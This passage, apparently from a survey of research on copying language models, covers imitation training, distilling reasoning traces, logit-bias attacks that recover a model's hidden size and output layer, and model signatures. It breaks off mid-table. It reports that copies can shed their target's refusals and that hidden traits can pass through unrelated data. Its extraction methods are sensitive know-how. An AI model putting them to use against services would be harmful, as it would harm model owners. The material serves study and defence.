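In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by making their own copies. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They did not need to query ChatGPT for their main data set, because users had already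 posted so many of its answers online. The data set combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord chat servers.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More training data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model raised them.

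Tests with correct answers gave a very different result. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics on Wikipedia) and HumanEval (small programming tasks). Training on the broad set of conversations did not raise the copies' scores on any of these tests, regardless of the amount of data, and sometimes lowered them. Using a larger base model again raised scores.

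The raters had responded largely to style, which the copies had learned very well. The last column below compares ChatGPT's answer with a second answer from ChatGPT.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | Copy, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
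| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, the copy answered a question about two reinforcement-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the error.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a language model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. They therefore advised developers of open models to build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

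"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" found that a copy can gain ability on a narrow task. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten example questions, had it write 6,000 more in the style of Natural Questions, with answers, and trained copies on only those 6,000.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions of the same kind | 22 | 27 |

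ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. This gain may not reflect a transfer of facts, because an answer counts only if it exactly matches the short correct answer.

Copies trained on conversations scored lower, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. By the same reasoning, training on 6,000 brief answers would have taught the copies to answer briefly, which may account for some of the gain.

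### Small models trained on reasoning traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before its final answer. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes six smaller models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning published Qwen and Llama models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

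The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 contains easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
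| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's samples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's samples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

These are gains in problem solving and programming, where Gudibande and colleagues had found none. DeepSeek also trained the same 32B base with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and imitation did much better. But the smallest model beat GPT-4o only at mathematics and was well behind it on the science questions and LiveCodeBench, so the size of the base model still mattered a great deal.

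In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 reasoning traces. They sent 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned the reasoning trace along with the answer. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

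| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| The same copy, made to reason for longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers made the copy reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to recheck its work.

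The AIME test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than after training on the selected 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −13 to +20 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had made by further training DeepSeek's 1.5B model, and found that most had not significantly improved on it. Small differences on AIME are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The rise from 8 problems to 15 is stronger evidence of improvement, especially as the copy also improved on the two larger tests.

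Small models gain less from a small set of traces. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen models trained on Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 traces with DeepSeek's models of the same sizes.

| Size | MATH, 1,000 traces | MATH, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples | AIME, 1,000 traces | AIME, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.6 | 81.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
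| 7B | 74.0 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 14B | 79.4 | 90.4 | 23.3 | 58.6 |
| 32B | 87.0 | 91.4 | 36.7 | 83.3 |

Besides the amount of data, the two 7B models differ in their starting point. DeepSeek's started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, while the other started from a general one. The AIME scores also differ widely from those in the original reports, which gave 50.0% and 72.6% for the two 32B models. Still, the gap on MATH shrinks from 39 points at 1.5B to 4 at 32B, which suggests that a strong base model needs far fewer traces.

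*Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that training on reasoning traces was worth the extra compute for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Traces that led to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that led to correct ones, so a small model that often fails also takes more compute to run.

### Why a trace can teach more than an answer

In one AIME problem in Muennighoff and colleagues' paper, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is for how many stack sizes up to 2,024 Bob can force a win, and the answer is 809.

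AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the answer to a question is 809, a copy guessing at random might give it a probability of 1/1000, for a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. Training on the answer alone can lower that loss by linking 809 to that question, which doesn't help the copy answer any other.

A trace breaks the problem into steps that the copy can learn to predict. The player to move loses with 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 or 12 tokens left, so the losing numbers have the form 5m or 5m + 2. From 1 to 2,024, there are 404 of the first kind and 405 of the second, for a total of 809. Each step follows from the ones before it, and the method of working out small cases and looking for a pattern applies to many other problems. Writing the steps down also lets the copy do more computation before it answers.

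Reasoning traces include the false starts and checks that finished solutions often leave out, so a copy trained on these traces can learn when to go back and try something else. This fits DistillGuard's result that removing the working from the training answers cut a copy's mathematics score by more than half.

### New ability, or ability the base model already had

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, and that the 1,000 traces only activated this ability. Their grader judged just 53.6% of the solutions in those traces correct, so the copy didn't need every solution to be right.

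*Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) adds support by reporting that traces from a logic game called K&K were a useful warm-up for general reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B. The benefit also appeared when the traces came from one of DeepSeek's distilled models instead of another Qwen-family model. These traces contain little mathematical or scientific knowledge, so they seem more likely to teach a way of working.

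One way to test this explanation is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time usually looks incapable after one attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises that rate to 80% makes the model far more useful, but doesn't enable it to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

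*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. DeepSeek's 7B model, trained on samples from R1, stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitation had given the model new reasoning patterns.

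Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, think the DeepSeek data added new knowledge. They trained a model only on a target's solutions to problems the model could already solve at least occasionally. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the range of problems it could solve did not meaningfully expand. A DeepSeek model trained on the 800,000 samples improved on both measures. However, DeepSeek's data was also far larger and included harder problems, so the comparison is inconclusive. Kim and colleagues infer that the data contained new knowledge but did not isolate it.

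Kim and colleagues also measured how much a copy can gain when it shares the target's base model. Their target was a 1.5B Qwen model that reinforcement learning had improved from 62.6% to 74.8% on MATH-500. They fine-tuned the original model on the target's correct solutions, up to eight for each training problem, and it reached 74.2%. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct solutions gave only 63.4%.

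So a copy can gain problem-solving ability, even if much of it was latent in the base model. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view of base models but conflicts with their finding that imitation does nothing for problem solving. Compared with 2023, the base models were stronger, the answers contained long traces, and the training questions were closer to the tests.

### What this implies for a closed API

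Unlike an outsider, DeepSeek could generate and select as many of R1's samples as it liked. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment is the closest to an attack on a commercial model, and it shows that an API that returns traces can reveal a lot. However, the experiment took about 59,000 queries, because they selected the 1,000 traces from that larger set.

A service can return the final answer without the reasoning trace. That should make copying less effective, but the answer may still include a worked solution. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trained copies on a mixture of full traces and final answers written after reasoning, and found that this made the copies more efficient to run. It doesn't show how well a copy trained without any traces would do.

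*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) turned records of a model's work, without the reasoning traces, into "skills" and gave these to a non-reasoning model. The skills recovered between 55% and more than 100% of the advantage that reasoning gave. Adding the traces to the records helped on one test and lowered the pass rate by ten percentage points on another, though chance may explain part of both differences. The method did not train a copy, so the results are only indirect evidence that hiding traces offers limited protection.

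If the traces mostly draw out existing ability, an attacker may not need a particular company's model, because traces from an open reasoning model could serve the same purpose. A closed model would be worth copying mainly for knowledge or methods that open models lack.

### Copies without the target's refusals

Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. An attacker who asks only harmless questions collects few or no refusals.

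In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested this with Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical data sets and fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at an estimated cost of $12. They then gave the models 50 handwritten harmful requests, on subjects such as self-harm and drug misuse, and 5,000 more that another model generated by rewording such requests. An automated classifier, LLaMA Guard, judged the answers.

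| Model | Did not refuse, handwritten requests | Unsafe, handwritten requests | Unsafe, generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (target) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The copy was less safe than both the target and its own base model on both sets. But the figures for Meditron are hard to reconcile. If it failed to refuse only 7 of the 50 handwritten requests, the classifier must have marked at least 26 refusals as unsafe to reach a total of 33. Either the classifier made many mistakes or a refusal was defined very differently for the two measures. The generated requests don't fully solve the problem, because they are rewordings judged by the same classifier.

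There is also little evidence that the copy acquired Meditron's medical ability. On harmless questions, its answers were less similar to Meditron's than those of the untrained LLaMA-3, scoring 0.42 against 0.50 on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. The copy scored slightly higher on a second measure, at 0.35 against 0.32. Jahan and Sun did not report how many medical questions the copy answered correctly.

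Another control would be to fine-tune LLaMA-3 on harmless medical answers written by people. If it became equally unsafe, the cause would be narrow fine-tuning in general rather than copying itself. Even without this control, the experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a copy trained on harmless answers cannot be relied on to refuse harmful requests as its target does.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

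Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a copy can also acquire traits that aren't visible in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a second model on what remained. When both models were built from the same starting model, the second sometimes developed the same preference.

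Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile in open models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

```
W = W₀ + (α/r) B A
```

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. In one experiment, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favourite animals and similar topics before training. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Removing the standard instruction that had preceded every training example reduced the rank 32 figure to 12.9%. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

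The effect can still occur in commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training procedure is not public. But an outsider copying a closed model usually has to start from a different one, which makes such transfer unlikely. The risk is greater when a company has built its service on a published model, as with the BERT services.

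## Recovering parameters from token probabilities

In the last four sections, attackers trained copies whose weights could be quite unlike the target's. An attacker who sees enough probabilities can instead solve directly for the matrix in a text model's last step, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved for the weights of a linear classifier.

### A private layer on a public encoder

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) starts with the easiest case for an attacker. A company takes a public encoder such as BERT, leaves it unchanged ("frozen") and trains only an output layer on top. The encoder is the part of the network that turns a text into a vector, so the attacker can compute the vector e for any text on their own computer and send the same text to the API.

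For each class k, the output layer has a list of weights aₖ and a constant bₖ, and the class's logit is aₖ · e + bₖ. To get log-probabilities, the softmax step subtracts the same amount from every logit. That amount cancels when the attacker takes the difference between two classes:

```
ln p₂ − ln p₁ = (a₂ − a₁) · e + (b₂ − b₁)
```

The attacker knows everything here except the two bracketed terms. BERT-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a two-class classifier has 769 unknowns, and 769 different texts are normally enough to find them. With 769 queries, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied an SST-2 sentiment classifier, and the copy agreed with the target on every test input. Krishna and colleagues had used 67,349 queries on the same task to reach about 95% agreement, though their target was fully fine-tuned.

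However, frozen encoders make poor classifiers. On SST-2, the target was right 75% of the time with a frozen encoder and 91% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, the figures were 43% and 83%. When the company also fine-tunes the encoder, the attacker's vectors are only approximately correct. Agreement between the copy and the target then fell to 83% on SST-2, with 1,821 queries, and to 44% on MNLI, where guessing would give about a third.

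For fine-tuned targets, the researchers combined the two kinds of attack. They trained a copy in the usual way, discarded its last layer, and solved for a new one using the copy's encoder and the answers they had already collected. When they used a tenth as many queries as the target had training examples, this raised accuracy in most of 18 combinations of model and task, usually by less than a point and at most by three. With fewer queries, it lowered accuracy more often, probably because the copy's encoder was still too different from the target's.

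The solving step also doesn't need unusual queries. Against a fine-tuned BERT-base, 1,536 ordinary film-review sentences gave 81% agreement, while the same number of random strings gave only 63%. A service that looks for gibberish would therefore miss the more effective attack, which uses ordinary sentences.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

The encoder of a closed large language model is private too, so an attacker can't compute e. Carlini and colleagues showed that its length, at least, is visible from outside. A language model turns a prompt p into a hidden vector g(p) of h numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

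```
z = W g(p)
```

The result z is the list of logits, and h is the model's hidden size, or width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, so in this LLaMA model only 8,192 of the 32,000 logits can vary freely.

A toy model with five tokens and h = 2 makes this concrete. (The numbers are invented.)

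| Token | Row of W | Logits, prompt 1 | Logits, prompt 2 | Logits, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| on | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| mat | (3, −3) | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). For "on" and prompt 3, for instance, the logit is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The attacker sees only the last three columns, not the hidden vectors or the rows of W. In every row, the logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1, minus the logit for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the columns for prompts 1 and 2. Since these two columns are enough to build all the others, h is 2.

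With real models, the attacker can't spot such patterns by eye, and rounding keeps them from being exact. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies along each independent direction. For the toy table these are 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the hidden size is 2. In a real table the later values are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker counts the values before the sudden drop.

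The attacker needs somewhat more than h prompts, because the drop doesn't appear in a table with fewer columns. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047 because the way the model normalises its hidden vectors removes one direction. The method was right to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757, and Carlini and colleagues found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

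### The layer, up to an unknown matrix

The same table gives the attacker a version of W. In the toy case, the first two columns of logits will do. If the attacker treats them as W, prompt 1 gets the hidden vector (1, 0), prompt 2 gets (0, 1) and prompt 3 gets (2, −1), and every logit comes out right. The real W has different numbers in it, though. In general, for any h-by-h matrix G that has an inverse,

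```
W g(p) = (W G) ( G⁻¹ g(p) )
```

so a model with last layer WG, and hidden vectors adjusted to match, would return exactly the same logits. An attacker can recover WG but can't tell which G it contains.

Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker could recover W exactly from the logits of an ordinary transformer. In principle, the outputs narrow G down to a rotation, possibly with a reflection, which would roughly halve the number of unknowns, but the researchers had no efficient way to do this.

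### How logit bias exposed the logits

Production APIs did not return logits, but several returned the top few log-probabilities and let customers set a logit bias, a number the service adds to a chosen token's logit before softmax. Customers use it to forbid a word or restrict a model to a fixed set of answers. OpenAI accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens at once.

A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the list of most likely ones, where its log-probability becomes visible. Let i be that token, R the token that was most likely to begin with, B the bias on i, and y the log-probabilities the API returns. Softmax has again subtracted the same amount from both, so

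```
zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B
```

If the API shows only the top two tokens for prompt 1 in the toy model, these are "on" and "sat" without a bias. With a bias of 10 on "mat", they are "mat" and "on", with log probabilities of −0.007 and −5.007. The difference is 5, and subtracting the bias gives −5, so the logit of "mat" is 5 below that of "on", as in the table. With five visible tokens, each query yields four such differences, and repeating this over the vocabulary gives every logit relative to R. The absolute values remain unknown, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

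An attacker can recover logits without log-probabilities, but it takes more queries. If the API returns only text, the attacker can search for the bias at which token i just overtakes token R, which equals the difference between their logits. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were visible.

### OpenAI's models, with OpenAI's permission

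Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before running the attack on its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes they found were exactly right, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
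| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the size costs less than extracting the whole layer because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens per prompt, not for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers extracted the whole layer only for ada and babbage. One sentence in the paper says the layer attack succeeded on all five models, but the results table shows that it was not carried out on the other three, to protect their weights.

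The typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, after choosing the G that best fit the recovered layer to the real one. For comparison, a randomly initialised layer was off by about 0.02 on open models. These results show that the attack works, but an outsider couldn't have measured the errors this way, because finding the best G requires the real weights.

In a post about the work, Carlini and colleagues say they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on production APIs. They told the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. The attack is still possible, but the researchers estimate that it now costs roughly ten times as much. Anthropic had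 never offered logit bias and was not exposed.

The researchers also suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would serve some of the same customers and leak much less. They proposed padding W with extra columns and feeding those columns random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

### What one layer is worth

The last layer of LLaMA 65B has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. Because G is unknown, an attacker would be missing 67 million numbers even within that layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the layer is half as wide and makes up about 1.9% of the model.

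The layer is also of little use on its own. In the attack on frozen BERT classifiers, it was the only secret part, so recovering it gave the attacker the complete model. With a closed language model, the attacker gets a table for turning hidden vectors into token scores but not the network that produces them. Carlini and colleagues see no direct way to extend the attack to the next layer down, because the step between the two layers is nonlinear. They also mention no immediate practical consequences. The attacker does learn the model's width, which gives some indication of its overall size.

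The result mattered because it was exact. An outsider obtained specific facts about a commercial model, and its owner confirmed them.

### The same weakness, found independently

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta reached the same result at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They used the set of outputs a model can produce, which they call its image, to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The API sometimes gave different probabilities for the same prompt, perhaps because several slightly different machines were serving the model, so they had to work out which answers belonged together.

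From nearly 6,000 outputs, Finlayson and colleagues found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. That would be an odd width for a language model, since developers tend to choose powers of two, and the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096. Faulty outputs can only add spurious directions to the table, so about 500 such outputs would explain the excess. The guess is reasonable, but the measurement alone doesn't establish it, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the figures that could have settled the matter. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, as other models of that width do, but this is a further guess that depends on the first.

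Their other main finding is that knowing the image reduces the number of queries needed for later prompts. In the toy model, an attacker who already has the columns for prompts 1 and 2 needs only the first two logits for prompt 3. These are 1 and 2, and the only mixture that fits them is twice the first column minus the second, which gives the other three logits. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, they estimate that this cuts a full set of probabilities from at least 20,000 calls to about 800. This would help an attacker who wants to train a copy on full probabilities, but only after making the queries needed to find the image.

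They also regard the leak as useful to customers, who could use it to detect updates that the company hadn't announced. If a model's outputs change but still fit the old image, the company has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the lower layers. If the image changes, the company has retrained the last layer.

### Low rank beyond the next token

The argument so far concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for the same structure over longer stretches of text. They built tables with a row for each opening text (a "history") and columns for the tokens that might follow each continuation (a "future"). The width of the last layer doesn't guarantee that such a table has this structure, because the model processes each combination of history and future separately.

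The tables were nevertheless approximately low-rank in a wide range of open models, so mixtures of relatively few rows could approximate all the others. This pattern held as the tables grew. It was absent at the start of training but appeared early on. Golowich and colleagues used it to continue a prompt without sending that prompt to the model. They expressed the prompt as a mixture of unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts, queried the model on those, and combined the logits into a coherent continuation.

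If a few thousand rows determined everything a model could write, an attacker could in principle rebuild its behaviour from them. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves a theorem along these lines. Its algorithm can learn any model of approximately low rank in time polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text, provided it can get the full log-probabilities after any text it chooses. The learner must be able to choose the texts, because even some models of rank 2 are believed to be infeasible to learn from random samples.

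The theorem's condition is much stricter than anything measured in the paper. It requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to shrink like 1/d raised to some large constant power. In OLMo2-1B, an open model, the error shrank like 1/d^0.1, and at that rate halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, produced readable but strange text. In one story, a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The theory describes a possible way to copy a whole model, but it is far from practical at present and needs full log-probabilities, which commercial APIs don't return.

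### Identifying a model by its outputs

A model's image works as a signature, because two models trained separately almost never share one. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one checkpoint (a saved state from training) of a small Pythia model did not fit the image of the checkpoint before or after it. The signature can be forged, however, because an outsider who extracts the image through the API can adjust another model's outputs to fit it.

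*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second constraint that is harder to fake. Nearly all current models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. In the toy model, the hidden vectors would lie on a circle, which W would turn into an ellipse. Real outputs lie on an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. In tests on four open models, each output fitted its own model's ellipse several orders of magnitude better than any other model's, even after the researchers had adjusted the output to fit the other models' images.

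Forging this signature seems to require finding the ellipse. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the hidden size, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues found the ellipse for a model with a hidden size of 64. At 4,096, the computation would take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times as long. The same calculation would narrow G down to a rotation, so the computing time also makes part of W hard to recover. Finlayson and colleagues can't rule out a faster method.

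In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, the same group (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) asked what an API would reveal if it listed tokens in order of probability without giving the probabilities. Most orders are impossible for any given model. Five tokens can appear in 120 orders, but the toy W can produce only 20 of them, because each of the ten pairs of tokens swaps places just twice as the hidden vector turns through a full circle. For real vocabularies, the possible share is vanishingly small. The researchers prove that constructing a matrix to fit a given set of orders is at least NP-hard in the worst case, and their practical attempts failed even for a 128 by 64 matrix.

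Complete token rankings leak an approximation to W, contrary to the earlier assumption that stealing the layer required probabilities. Listing only the top tokens prevents this if the list is short enough, and such a list can still be long enough to identify the model. It has to be quite long, though. Telling the open model Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens in the one ranking tested.

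These signatures could help a company show that leaked weights are its own, or help a customer check which model is answering. They wouldn't expose a copy made by distillation, because such a copy has its own last layer. In the ranking experiments, even a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 left the model unable to produce any of the original model's full rankings.

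### What current APIs still expose

Access to log-probabilities has become less common in newer models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what recent commercial models return.

| Model | Released | Log-probabilities | Most tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
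| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | in some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | in some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | no | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | – |
| Claude, all versions | – | no | – |

Documentation can suggest broader access. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented limits of 20 tokens for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with a warning that some of DeepSeek's reasoning models may restrict the option. Outside the largest companies, practice varies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 (23%) of the 710 working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, returned log-probabilities.

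Recent papers disagree about whether APIs still offer logit bias. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) says OpenAI's API still offers it, along with the top token's log-probability, and Finlayson and colleagues relied on logit bias in October 2025. But Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers no longer let customers bias logits and show only one log-probability per token. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between older and newer models.

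If an API accepts logit biases but returns no probabilities, an attacker can still learn the absolute level of the logits, which can't be recovered even from full probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, do this by exploiting the way computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is twice as wide just above 32 as just below. The size of the logit therefore determines whether adding a tiny bias changes it or is lost to rounding. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give exactly the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875, but with suitable biases a different token wins in each case.

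The method recovered the absolute level for all 128 test prompts on a small Qwen model, in each of three widely used serving programs. Chen and Gong also recovered the whole last layer of a very small model (512 tokens by 64 dimensions) from chosen tokens alone, up to the usual unknown G. The basic method assumes that the model's scores stay the same when the attacker repeats a prompt, but they did not in the OpenAI API that Finlayson and colleagues studied in 2024. A service can close the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. In controlled tests, this removed every difference the researchers had observed.

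Ellis and colleagues tried the opposite restriction, in which the API allows no logit bias and returns only the log-probability of the token the model produces. Their attack, NightVision, sends prompts made of odd mixtures of characters, which almost any token might follow. It samples each prompt up to a million times, until many of the same tokens have appeared after most of the prompts, and then looks for the drop in the singular values. It also estimates the number of layers from the time the service takes to process long prompts.

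Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For a group of larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for the number of parameters. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the attack with logit bias. At $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's width would cost $400,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues found ada's exact width for $1.

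## Copying campaigns against commercial language models

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they computed the last layers of its models. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government described unauthorized copying on a much larger scale, which they attributed mostly to Chinese AI companies. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers, so it matters what each one counted and how it linked the traffic to a particular company.

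According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI complained first, in a February 12 memo to US lawmakers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models and those of other leading developers, and had noticed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. It also told the lawmakers that Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. That statement describes a possible use of the models' answers without tracing any released model to them. Google also warned about model cloning that week.

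### Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after OpenAI's memo, gave far more detail. The company reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. In the table, "agentic" work means tasks that a model carries out in many steps, usually with software tools.

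| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What tied them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
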